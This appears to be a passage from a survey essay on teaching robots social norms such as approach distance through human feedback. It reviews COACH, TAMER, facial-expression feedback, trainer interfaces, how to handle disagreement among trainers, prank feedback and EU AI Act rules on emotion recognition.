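| 80 cm | +10 | 0 |

Trainers praise a rude robot for stopping at 50 cm but criticize a polite one for doing the same. They give more praise for bigger improvements and gradually stop praising the right distance as the robot adopts it, which would explain why some trainers give less feedback over time.

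The trainers' feedback to the dogs only roughly matched this model. A dog that had always been "alright" was doing what it usually did, so its step had an advantage of zero, yet the trainers gave that step the lowest score of all. They seem to have punished the dog for failing to improve.

COACH doesn't learn a reward model. It uses the feedback *f* to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α *f* ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*).

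Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the robot takes the action, θ are the adjustable numbers that determine this probability, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Dividing by π gives rare actions a larger change each time, which makes up for the robot trying them less often.

In a simple example, a robot either stops or rolls forward, and its probability of stopping is 1/(1 + *e*^−θ), where θ is a single number. At θ = 0, this probability is 50%. With α = 1, if the robot stops and the trainer gives +1, θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of stopping rises to 62%. A second +1 for stopping raises it to 71%. A −1 for the first stop would have lowered it to 38%, and no feedback would have left it at 50%.

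The rule works fairly well with trainers who praise everything. At θ = 0, a +1 for stopping raises θ by 0.5 and a +1 for rolling forward lowers it by 0.5, so equal praise for both actions cancels out on average. The cancellation is imperfect in a short session, and people don't praise everything equally. A program that adds up future rewards may instead repeat the same loop of actions to collect the praise.

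MacGlashan and colleagues argue that if feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can end up with an inferior policy whether people's feedback follows the advantage, the reward or the correct policy. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

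### COACH on a robot

For the physical trials, one of COACH's developers used a Nintendo Wii controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, based on a camera image that the trainer couldn't see. The trainer could give feedback of +1, −1 or +4.

The program applied each press to what the robot was doing six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For a press of +1 or −1, the weight halved with every 0.45 seconds further back. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so one press rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

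The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, it approached a pink ball when the ball was far away and backed off when the ball was near, similar to keeping a conversational distance. Two others needed training in stages. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and then pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

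TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but not the two staged ones, and it tended to forget what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately reproduced the forgetting. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after they rewarded it once for doing so.

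In a hypothetical example, if the rapid presses trained TAMER to predict 5 points for staying still, and it predicts 3 for moving, one press worth 1 may lower its prediction for staying still to 2, below the 3 for moving. TAMER lowers its estimate of an action's value when praise is weaker than predicted, whereas in COACH any praise strengthens the action.

These trials have the same weakness as Nexi's. The only trainer was an expert, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports and TAMER doesn't. The results are also qualitative, with no count of repeated attempts. COACH's assumption about delay also needs adjusting to the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, found that a delay of just over a second worked for its trainers, instead of 0.2 seconds. A robot that meets a new customer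 every hour has little time to find the right delay.

### Mixing instruction with evaluation

Sophie's trainers used the feedback channel to give instructions because they had no other channel. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, researchers at Brown University had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could either tell the robot what to do or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods.

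Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's choice between the two methods depended on how the robot had just performed, how much it had learned overall and how much they had come to trust it. So a robot's progress affects the kind of feedback people give as well as whether they praise or criticise. The systematic switching suggests that people found each method useful for something, and weren't just trying both because both were offered.

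In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) designed an algorithm that learns from both demonstrations and evaluative feedback. Their simulated robot moves around a grid of 50 squares in five colours, and some of the colours mark prohibited rooms. The robot keeps an estimate of the reward for each colour and works out its policy from these estimates.

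An instruction changes the estimates so that the resulting policy makes the instructed action more likely. An evaluation with score *f* makes the action the robot took more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, and scores further from zero cause larger changes. The program does this by reducing −ln π(instructed action) for an instruction and −*f* ln π(action taken) for an evaluation. Both kinds of feedback shape the same reward function, and feedback about one red square applies to every red square.

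Hsiung and colleagues trained their robot with simulated teachers, not people. More instruction tended to reduce norm violations, and more evaluation tended to get the robot to its goal more often. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise, although the proportions made only a modest difference.

More worryingly, the results depended on how the teacher evaluated actions. A simulated teacher who judged each action against ideal behaviour, ignoring the robot's history, taught far-sighted robots (those with a high discount factor) to reach the goal without breaking norms. A teacher who scored actions by their advantage over the robot's current policy did much worse. Its far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke norms on the way, while those with a low discount factor kept the norms but rarely reached the goal.

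Yet the dog experiment suggests that real trainers judge partly by progress. The two findings are compatible, because Hsiung and colleagues' program treats a score as a response to the latest action alone, while COACH is designed for scores that depend on the robot's policy. The same feedback can be good or bad data, depending on whether the algorithm interprets it as the trainer intended.

The Brown group also made teaching less laborious. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), simulated teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of judging every step inside them, and the robot learned faster and better. A restaurant manager would probably also teach by room, with an instruction such as "Don't go through the kitchen."

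### The spirit of a norm

Some philosophers and roboticists doubt that any amount of approval and disapproval can teach a norm properly. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that people who follow a norm also understand what it is for, and so know when it doesn't apply. For example, waiters who clear plates know to leave the plate of someone who is still eating.

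One of their examples is a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on a dropped kerb to wait for the traffic light and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the crossing. Waiting for the light is normally good manners. A bystander could have pressed "bad", but the robot would not have learned from that whether to avoid dropped kerbs, wheelchairs or waiting. If it had been told that it was blocking somebody's only way off the road, it could also have learned to keep clear of ramps and narrow doorways.

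Arnold and Scheutz add that people react mildly to someone who follows a norm literally but misses its point. They roll their eyes or trust the person a little less, which is weak feedback. Arnold and Scheutz are just as sceptical of preference comparisons. They ask how many comparisons it would take to teach "wait for your turn", and point out that two actions may be equally bad and that people who rate the morality of actions may disagree too much to reveal a clear preference.

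Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot's good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new ones. A robot that has learned never to push people, for example, would not push a distracted pedestrian out of the way of a truck. They are responding to a version of the view that a robot's behaviour is what matters, and that if it never blocks a wheelchair user, few people will care whether it knows why.

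They are right that a reason covers more cases than a score. But their evidence consists of scenarios, and we need experiments to find out how well a reward model generalises. The model needs inputs that describe what matters, such as whether someone has another way past, and enough examples in which it matters. People also learn from imperfect approval. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, as Jérémy summarises it on the Alignment Forum, starts from the observation that norms roughly convey what to do even though approval is sparse and unreliable. Its main example is how people learn language.

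In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulate how social feedback trains an internal reward model, which keeps generating rewards when nobody is there to give them. This partly explains how a lesson can last after the teacher leaves, but the model still learns from scores rather than reasons.

Arnold and Scheutz want to combine learning from data with explicit reasoning, so that someone can tell a robot "this aisle is not safe" and have it adjust at once. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* is a step towards this. Their program infers from demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state, forces the robot to take the obligatory ones and leaves the rest to reinforcement learning. Sethuraman and colleagues' navigation system goes further in one respect, because it keeps users'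 remarks as written rules, and a remark can include the reason for the rule. The Brown participants tended to add instructions to their evaluations, which suggests that people would instruct robots this way if they could.

### Faces that nobody meant as feedback

Implicit feedback is even harder to interpret, because a smile can express amusement or frustration as well as satisfaction. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from data what people's reactions mean, whereas Kingsford's reward formula had relied on assumed meanings.

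Researchers showed 17 people a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had reason to care how it did. The researchers didn't ask them to teach the taxi and told them only that the study was recording their reactions.

A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's reward from a few seconds of facial and head movements. Its input didn't include the game, so the researchers could apply the network to a different task.

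Six of the researchers also tried the network's task themselves. They watched the recordings, with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and 0.33 if one of the three pairs is the wrong way round. They averaged 0.21, and one scored below 0. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one who did clearly better than chance.

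The network did better than chance on unseen recordings from the same 17 people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi learned from their faces as it drove, and with nine of them it did better than a taxi that moved at random. The network also ranked eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish, with a τ of 0.70 when the researchers averaged the reactions of the people who watched each one.

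This is good evidence that faces carry some information about a robot's success. It is weaker evidence about manners, because a courteous approach has no score that could be used to train the network to interpret reactions. The watchers also sat alone in a room with nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect whether a reaction concerns the robot, so a distracted person would mislead it. A robot with one customer would also lack the benefit of averaging over several watchers.

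Ready-made software can misread facial expressions. Gunes and Churamani applied networks trained on public face datasets to people doing office-like tasks, and the networks labelled people who were concentrating as surprised or in a negative mood. They might also mislabel a diner reading a menu.

### Asking people what their own reactions meant

Manners have no objective score, so a researcher can ask the person who reacted to a robot to rate what it did. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 people sat for a robot photographer called Shutter. Before each photo, the robot took four actions, such as centring the person's face, telling a joke or turning its camera away from them. The participants then watched a video of their session and scored each action from 1 to 7 for photographic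 proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment.

These scores also show how consistent participants were with themselves. After each photo, they filled in a short survey about the robot's overall performance. The sum of their scores for the individual actions correlated with the survey at 0.67 for social appropriateness and at similar levels for the other two qualities. This agreement is moderate, and it may overstate their consistency, since someone who gives high marks to everything will do so in both.

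Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the scores from people's faces, gaze and head movements. Its predictions of proficiency were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always guessing the average score, but its predictions of social appropriateness were not significantly better.

Even the result for proficiency may partly reflect the type of action the robot had taken, which the network also received. From that alone, the network could learn that people dislike a photographer who points the camera away from them. A fairer comparison would have been the average score for each type of action.

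For a robot meant to learn norms from people's reactions, the finding on social appropriateness matters most, and it is discouraging. It doesn't prove that faces are uninformative, because the study had only 40 participants, most of them students, and a robot that tells weak jokes is at most mildly inappropriate. People's faces would presumably be easier to read if the robot had just bumped their chairs. Still, the finding is consistent with the robo-waiter experiment, in which customers preferred the version that learned from their words to the one that learned from their faces.

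### When trainers disagree

Suppose every trainer is attentive and means by their feedback exactly what the program assumes. When they watch a robot pass someone in a corridor, 60% might still prefer a wide pass, while the other 40% prefer a close one, perhaps because a wide pass gets in other people's way.

The preference-comparison formula turns this split into a difference in reward. The program fits the data best when it predicts a wide choice 60% of the time, which requires a gap of

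ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The gap is small, as it should be when people are nearly evenly divided. But a robot that maximises reward always takes the option with the higher reward, so it passes wide every time, even though 40% of people would prefer that it didn't. It would behave the same way if 99% of people preferred passing wide and the gap were 4.6.

Choosing at random in proportion to the vote would be fairer in a sense, but it would please fewer people. If 60% of people prefer a robot to pass wide, one that did so 60% of the time would satisfy 52% of those it met (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always passed wide.

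The size of the gap does matter once other rewards are added. If a wide pass takes longer and the designers subtract 0.5 points for the delay, the robot passes close every time. A small change in the time penalty thus switches which group the robot pleases. The gap also reflects how many people prefer each option, not how much they care. If the 40% have only a slight preference and a close pass frightens the others, the data look the same as if the 40% cared a lot and the others had only a slight preference.

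The split also doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or are individually inconsistent. If 60% of responses favor the wide pass, it could be that 60% of people always choose it, or that everybody is unsure and chooses it 60% of the time. Researchers can find out by showing people the same pair twice. In the first case everyone gives the same answer again, and in the second only 52% do. This requires only a few extra questions, and the result determines which remedy makes sense.

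### Remedies for disagreement

*Noise models* treat some of the feedback as error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests a method for learning from diverse users on simulated trainers with five flaws. The trainers sometimes answer at random, give extra weight to the end of a clip, make mistakes, skip questions and fail to distinguish close cases. In the harsher of two settings, they flip 20% of the labels by mistake and skip another 25%.

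If everybody prefers a wide pass but a fifth of the answers are slips, 80% of the answers will favour a wide pass, and a program given the error rate can recover the true preference. The same reasoning fails for the 60–40 split, because explaining it as a unanimous preference means treating 40% of the answers as mistakes and so dismissing everyone who likes a close pass. Random noise also describes the dog trainers poorly, because their scores changed for a reason.

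A second version of *Pref-GUIDE* uses a related approach, voting. It trains a separate reward model for each of its 50 people and has all the models vote on which moment in each pair is better. If 30 models prefer one, the label is 0.6. Voting worked about as well with all 50 people as with the 15 who scored best on cognitive tests. Without voting, the models from all 50 people did slightly worse than the older GUIDE method in one game. Using the proportion of votes as the label also worked better than recording only the majority's choice.

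In the games, everyone shared a goal, so the voters' differences were mostly errors, which tend to cancel out. In the corridor, voting would produce the same 60% as before, so the robot would pass wide every time.

*Personalisation* removes the disagreement by learning about each person separately. In principle, the robot could pass each person the way they prefer. This suits a regular customer or a resident of a care home, and the robo-waiter needed only four tasks to improve on its crowd-trained policy. It is of little use to a delivery robot that passes somebody once. Personalisation can also conflict with the norm. A customer may like it when the robot lets her jump the queue, but, as Arnold and Scheutz observe, the other customers will see it and may expect the same.

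*Context labels* help when disagreement comes from differences between situations. Suppose half of the comparisons came from a wide lobby, where 90% of people preferred a wide pass, and half from a crowded corridor, where only 30% did, so that 60% preferred it overall. If the setting is recorded, the program fits a gap of 2.20 in favour of a wide pass in the lobby and 0.85 in favour of a close one in the corridor. The robot then satisfies 80% of people instead of 60%, without knowing anything about them individually. This is probably the best remedy to try first because norms vary so much by setting, but each added label leaves less data for each situation, and the robot must be able to recognise the settings.

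*Separate models for groups* lie between one model for everyone and one for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* sorts users into clusters by their feedback and examines how well this works when each user gives little feedback. In the corridor, the robot would keep one model for people who like a wide pass and another for those who like a close pass, and would have to guess which group an approaching person belonged to. If its guesses are right 80% of the time for both groups, it satisfies 80% of people. If they are right less than 60% of the time, passing everyone wide would satisfy more people.

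A robot that meets a stranger in a corridor has no feedback from that person to guess from. It would have to go by appearance, such as age or sex, and could easily end up with rules as crude as Pepper's, which gave most women more space than men. It may do better to ask, and Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people to clarify or resolve a disagreement about a norm, though they have not yet built one that does.

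## Tests of trainer interfaces

A robot needs a trainer interface to ask a stranger how much room she wants and to receive her answer. The interface consists of the buttons, screens, microphones and cameras through which feedback reaches the robot, together with whatever the robot shows or says about its own state. Its design affects how much feedback people give and how much the robot can learn from it.

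### What designers have to decide

In Metz and colleagues' scheme, software turns each raw measurement, such as a button press or a camera image, into a target (the behaviour the person was judging) and a value (how good she thought it was). A thumbs-down button gives the value directly, but the software must infer the target. With a camera image of her face, it must infer both.

Designers first decide whether only the customer may give feedback, or also the staff and anyone walking past. They choose a channel, such as a button or speech, and decide whether one judgement covers a single movement, an approach to the table or the whole visit. They also set a scale, which needs a way to record "no opinion" unless silence is to count as approval. Finally, they decide how much of the robot's perception and plans to show the trainer. Knox and colleagues, for example, gave Nexi an alarm that went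 off when the robot lost track of the object.

Feedback also depends on whether the robot asks for it. Metz and colleagues point out that when feedback is optional, the people who give it tend to feel strongly. Suppose 10 of 100 diners dislike how the robot approaches, and half of them press a button to say so, while only 5 of the 90 contented diners press "good". The robot gets as many complaints as compliments, although 90% of diners were content. Asking everyone would give a more accurate figure but would interrupt every diner's meal.

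### How people signal to a robot waiter

In *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots*, 24 people wore headsets that added a virtual robot waiter to a real room. An operator behind them controlled the robot. The participants were talking to two actors who played potential employers, so they had good reason not to give the robot much attention. In 13 situations, such as getting the wrong drink, they signalled to the robot however they liked.

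Most people signaled with their hands. Of 624 signals, 84% included a deliberate gesture, 34% included speech, and only four included a facial expression. Some participants thought it improper to make faces at a waiter, and others doubted that a robot would notice. The headset may also have discouraged facial expressions, since it covers part of the face.

In three of the situations, the robot said "Please rate my service", and participants had to praise it, criticise it or decline. The last column gives the chance that two responses picked at random were the same.

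| What participants had to convey | Most common deliberate responses | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Good rating | Thumb up (46%), thumb up with words (21%), words alone (10%) | 26% |
| Bad rating | Words alone (19%), thumb down (17%), two kinds of wave (6%) | 7% |
| No rating | Dismissive wave (17%), other wave (15%), nothing (10%) | 7% |

People criticise the robot in many more ways than they praise it. A program that recognised only a raised or lowered thumb would catch about two thirds of the praise but perhaps a fifth of the criticism, so it would greatly overestimate how much people liked the robot. A dismissive wave is also hard to interpret, because participants used it both to send away a robot that was hanging around, which is a complaint about its manners, and to decline to rate it.

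Participants used speech for 42% of their signals to the robot when they were leading the conversation but only 26% when they were listening, because they did not want to talk over somebody else. Some hid their gestures below the table, where a robot's camera might miss them. Several said they would rather rate the robot on a touchscreen, and a few wanted buttons on the table.

The researchers told the participants, most of whom were students, to assume that the robot could recognise anything. The results therefore show which signals the participants would like to use, but not which ones a real robot would interpret correctly.

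### Buttons, touch, speech, screens and faces

No experiment seems to have compared all five channels for evaluative feedback. Direct comparisons of ways to give demonstrations are easier to find. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm by guiding it by hand, with a joystick or with gestures. Hand guidance took the least effort and succeeded most often on the more delicate tasks, but the joystick was best for simply picking up pegs. The 12 students in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) also needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to steer it remotely. The best channel for feedback probably depends on the task as well, though people can't guide a robot's approach by hand while they are eating.

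The table therefore combines results from separate studies with some judgement.

| Channel | Delay | Effort | Ambiguity | Use by untrained passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Usually about a second or less | One press, with a free hand | Clear value, unclear target | Possible if the button is on the robot or the table |
| Touch | Similar to a button | The person has to reach the robot | A tap may be a greeting | Needs little explanation, but brings people close to a moving machine |
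| Speech | The robot has to wait for the end of the remark and interpret it | Low, unless the person is talking to someone else | Can name the fault, but software can mishear | Natural, but difficult in a noisy street |
| Screen rating | After the event | The person has to stop, read and choose | Clear value for a whole visit, with no detail | Unlikely from people who are walking |
| Facial reading | The face may react at once, but the software needs a short stretch of video | None | High, since the expression may have nothing to do with the robot | Needs no instructions, but people may not know it is happening |

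Touch is particularly awkward for teaching distance. A person who wants the robot further away would have to move towards it to say so.

### Key presses and faces in a science museum

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of facial feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a TAMER program to play a version of Super Mario. They gave feedback with two keys while a camera recorded their faces. The program learned only from the keys, but the researchers told some visitors that their expressions would count too. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard of the family members or friends training in the same room.

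Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a key press was positive or negative. They tested it on people whose recordings they had not used for training. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors thought only the keys counted | 66% | 73% |
| Visitors thought their faces counted too | 70% | 78% |

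Errors of this size weaken the feedback considerably. Suppose a visitor approves of an action every time, and a program records +1 for each correct reading and −1 for each mistake. The average is 0.56 at 78% accuracy and 0.32 at 66%, so the program would need many more reactions to learn the same thing.

To see whether that was enough, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions and trained the program on the predictions instead of the key presses. In three of the four groups, it did only slightly better than a program trained on random feedback. In the group with the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the program reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 for a program that received the correct sign every time.

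Reading facial expressions worked best when people were posing for the camera, which made their expressions closer to explicit feedback than to implicit feedback. The task was also easier because the test used only the moments when somebody pressed a key. A robot waiter would have to work out which of a diner's expressions were about its service. Li and colleagues did not try live learning from faces, partly because people smile for many reasons unrelated to the program.

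The feedback scale also made a difference. The original system gave more weight to several presses in quick succession, and its performance dropped when trainers taught harder tricks but later recovered. Programs that received only a plus or a minus did not recover, even when every sign was correct. A thumbs-up icon that can't register "much better" may have the same drawback.

### Combining ratings with behaviour

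Maroto-Gómez and colleagues compared explicit, implicit and combined feedback over four weeks. Their desktop robot, Mini, learned which photos, videos and music 24 students liked. Each student completed at least five 20-minute sessions. Eight of them rated every activity from 0 to 5 on a touchscreen. Another eight never rated anything, and Mini calculated a score from their behaviour:

score = 2 × (the user chose the activity) + 2 × (the user didn't cancel it) + 1 × (it lasted about as long as usual),

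where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. For the remaining eight, Mini asked for a rating about half the time and averaged it with this score. When it didn't ask, it used the score alone.

Mini started with an estimate of 5 for every activity and moved the estimate halfway towards each new score. The researchers compared the final estimates with ratings the students had given in a survey beforehand.

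| Feedback | Typical error, in points | Correlation with the survey | Activities per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.36 | 0.57 | 5.9 |
| Implicit | 1.66 | 0.18 (not significant) | 6.9 |
| Combined | 0.77 | 0.81 | 9.5 |

The combined group got the best results, although Mini asked them only half as often. The three groups spent similar amounts of time with the robot, so being asked every time did not discourage people.

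I would be cautious about crediting the mixture for the whole improvement.

The combined group also did more activities, which gave Mini more chances to correct its initial estimates. One student in the explicit group never heard the "noise" recordings, so Mini's estimate for those recordings stayed at 5, although the student had rated them 2. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the groups ran each activity, but with eight people per group they could have detected only a large difference.

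The implicit formula is also crude, because an activity that Mini chose could never score more than 3, however much the student enjoyed it. A rating of 5 would raise that score to 4, which may be why occasional questions helped so much. A similar formula for a robot waiter might count whether the customer called it over and whether she waved it away, with an occasional question as a check. But the study was about tastes, which people don't demand that others share, so it doesn't show that combining implicit scores with questions would work for norms.

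### Showing trainers the robot's confidence or results

Trainers may give better feedback if they know how the robot is doing. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested two ways of showing them in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. Fifty-one people trained TAMER to play Tetris. Some saw a bar graph of the program's uncertainty about its moves, some saw one of its scores in past games, and the rest saw neither.

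Both graphs, one of uncertainty and one of past scores, led people to train for longer and give more feedback. People who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their programs played worse than those trained by people who saw no graph. The programs whose trainers saw past scores played better.

The explanation is probably how the program measured uncertainty. The measure depended on how much feedback the program already had for similar situations, so any press would lower the bar, whether or not the judgement was right. In a simulation, Li and colleagues showed that trainers who try to shrink the bar can end up giving poor feedback.

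Two earlier experiments found that a trainer interface can change how much feedback people give without improving the learner's performance. Knox and colleagues made a program behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. People responded with more feedback, but the program performed worse overall. Thomaz and Breazeal had a simulated robot show its uncertainty by where it looked. Trainers gave less redundant guidance, but the robot learned no better.

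A restaurant robot has no obvious equivalent of the helpful graph because table manners, unlike Tetris, have no score. Displaying how many diners had pressed "good" that day might encourage people to press it. The share of recent customers who moved their chairs away would be harder to manipulate and closer to what the designers care about, although some people move just to get comfortable.

### Judging a plan before the robot carries it out

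Feedback normally comes too late to prevent the first mistake. In Knox, Stone and Breazeal's prototype, the robot Nexi announced its next movement, so the trainer could object beforehand. But the trainer can tell little about where the robot will end up from movements as small as "left" or "right". A person can judge a larger action, such as "put the cup down here", much more easily.

*Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) presents SEED, a system based on this idea. Its robot arm has a small set of ready-made skills for reaching, picking up, placing, pushing and opening its gripper. At each step, it chooses a skill and a location. Before the arm moves, a screen shows the trainer a camera image of the workspace, with a red dot and line marking the location and a green bar showing the angle of the gripper. If the dot is too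 far from a broom handle, for example, the trainer presses "bad" and the arm doesn't move. The system learns from both good and bad judgements.

Early in training, the trainer judges plans from the picture alone. The arm begins to carry out approved plans once the trainer trusts its choices. Because most early plans are bad, the program learns from equal numbers of good and bad examples drawn from its memory.

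SEED learned three tasks on a real robot arm: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy away in a drawer, and cooking a hot dog. With the same amount of feedback, TAMER completed none of them. SEED's trainer judged whole skills, each involving about 100 of the small movements that TAMER's trainer had to judge individually, so each button press covered far more of the task.

Judging plans beforehand also made training safer. In the sweeping task, 1.1% of SEED's steps led to damage, an emergency stop or a failure that someone had to fix, compared with 8.5% for a program that used the same skills but learned from a hand-written reward. TAMER's rate was 0.25% per small movement, which comes to about one in four over the length of a skill.

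These results come from a robot arm with one trainer per task, who trained it twice and did much better the second time, but a passer-by would get only one attempt. For a robot waiter, the skills might be "approach from the customer's left" and "stop 80 cm away", and the screen could mark the stopping place on a picture of the table. The customer might still misjudge the distance, since the *Point of View* experiment found that a close pass disturbs people less when they see it from above than from where they stand. She would also be approving only the choice of skill and location. If the ready-made approach cuts between two people on the way, the robot could do something rude that she never saw on the screen.

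### Turning remarks into navigation settings

A customer's remark such as "keep further away from me" gives the robot more information than a thumbs-down could, but a navigation policy needs numbers. In Sethuraman and colleagues' system, a vision-language model describes the scene, one language model turns the remark into a written rule, and a second language model converts the rules that apply into settings. The rule-writing model can add, change or delete a rule, and it should reject any that conflicts with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. The second language model produces four numbers from 0 to 1, for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.

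The researchers tested the steps separately. On 70 photographs, the model they chose for the first step named the type of room correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 54% of the objects. (They used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.) On 27 scenes, the best language model's four numbers differed from the researchers' own by an average of 0.10. Twenty-four people then entered their preferences through a graphical interface and rated the resulting rules, giving those from the better model 6.35 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret. They never saw a robot act on their rules, and the paper reports no test with speech, which would add the risk of mishearing.

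In separate trials, a Toyota robot drove past a person in three places, five times with its normal settings and five times after being told to stay as far from people as it could.

| Place | Average distance, normal | Average distance, instructed | Speed, normal | Speed, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 m | 1.25 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Kitchen | 1.42 m | 2.01 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
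| Supermarket | 0.94 m | 1.23 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The robot followed the instruction but also slowed down, which nobody had requested. It also slowed down when told to be efficient. In the kitchen, its path shrank from 3.26 m to 2.96 m, but its speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. At those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14.

Delay is a bigger obstacle to live feedback. The three steps took about 9.6, 5.9 and 3.3 seconds, or about 19 seconds in all if they run one after another. Meanwhile, the robot keeps driving on its old settings. Its normal trips lasted only 12 to 14 seconds, so it would have passed the person before it had processed "too close". The system is better suited to standing instructions from someone who lives or works with the robot than to objections from someone it is about to pass.

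Sethuraman and colleagues also expect failures when a model detects a person who isn't there or misses one who is, because the settings would change for no good reason. When a new rule contradicts an old one, the language model deletes the old rule, but the researchers think the robot should ask the user first.

### Pranks and hostile feedback

If a robot deletes old rules whenever a new one contradicts them, the last person to speak controls it. In a restaurant, a teenager could cancel what the manager had taught the robot by telling it to drive as close to people as possible. The robot could then bother people, even though the rule against collisions would stop it from hitting them.

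Some volunteers give useless feedback even in a supervised study. Li and colleagues discarded the data of 63 of their 561 museum visitors. Ten had ordinary problems, such as a failed internet connection. The other 53, about 9% of all visitors, did not understand the instructions, pressed the two keys alternately at random when they got stuck, or interrupted their relatives. The researchers could remove these visitors' data afterwards because they had recordings and knew who each participant was, but a robot that learns as it receives feedback would already have changed its behaviour.

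A few people can also outweigh many if the program adds up presses, as TAMER does. Suppose 40 diners each press "bad" once because the robot stops 20 cm away, and a child presses "good" 60 times for fun. The total is +20, so the robot learns to stop at 20 cm. If the program counted each person once, the result would be 40 to 1 against stopping there. But it would then have to tell people apart, perhaps by their faces, which many diners would mind more than the robot stopping too close. Counting only one press per table or per minute is cruder but doesn't require identifying anyone.

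Hostile feedback is harder to filter, because a kick may be vandalism or a fair response to a collision. It seems sensible to let strangers' feedback adjust the robot only within limits the operator sets, and to have a person review any violent reaction before the robot learns from it.

### Bystanders and consent

The museum visitors signed consent forms, and parents signed for anyone under 18. Li and colleagues discarded data from five participants who lacked parental consent. A robot on a pavement can't collect signatures, and its camera captures children and bystanders.

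Pressing a feedback button shows that a person means to teach the robot, though it is not formal consent to research. By contrast, people may not even know that a robot is reading their faces.

The European Union's AI Act restricts facial reading. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere the Act permits systems that infer emotions from faces or other biometric data, but since August 2026 their operators have had to inform the people exposed to them. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, though the EU has moved to postpone those duties until December 2027. Data protection law also applies whenever a recording shows an identifiable person.

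A restaurant could therefore probably let a robot infer customers' emotions from their faces if it told them. But the restaurant is also a workplace, so the robot would have to avoid inferring the emotions of waiters who enter the camera's view.

Under the Act, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The rules therefore probably don't cover a robot that backs off when somebody steps away, but they do cover one that labels the person "annoyed". The museum network falls somewhere in between, because it predicted a key press directly from a face without naming an emotion.

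### Comparisons still to be run in public

Researchers do not seem to have compared buttons, speech and facial expressions as feedback from people who come across a robot in a street, shop or restaurant. McQuillin and colleagues compared speech with facial expressions, but in a laboratory. The virtual waiter study took place in a shared workspace that other people sometimes walked through, but it used recruited participants, and the robot existed only in their headsets. Lindsey learned from visitors in a museum, but only through its camera. Researchers also do not appear to have tested whether pedestrians object earlier, or give more useful objections, when a robot displays its intended path, or which feedback channel attracts the most pranks.

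A delivery company could run such a comparison fairly cheaply. It could fit a third of its robots with two large buttons, a third with a microphone and a printed invitation to comment, and a third with a code to scan, then rotate the equipment every month. Researchers walking behind some of the robots could ask passers-by what they thought of the robot and compare their answers with the feedback it received. Even if only one passer-by in a thousand responded, a robot that passes 200 people a day would get one response every five days, and a fleet of 100 would get 20 a day.
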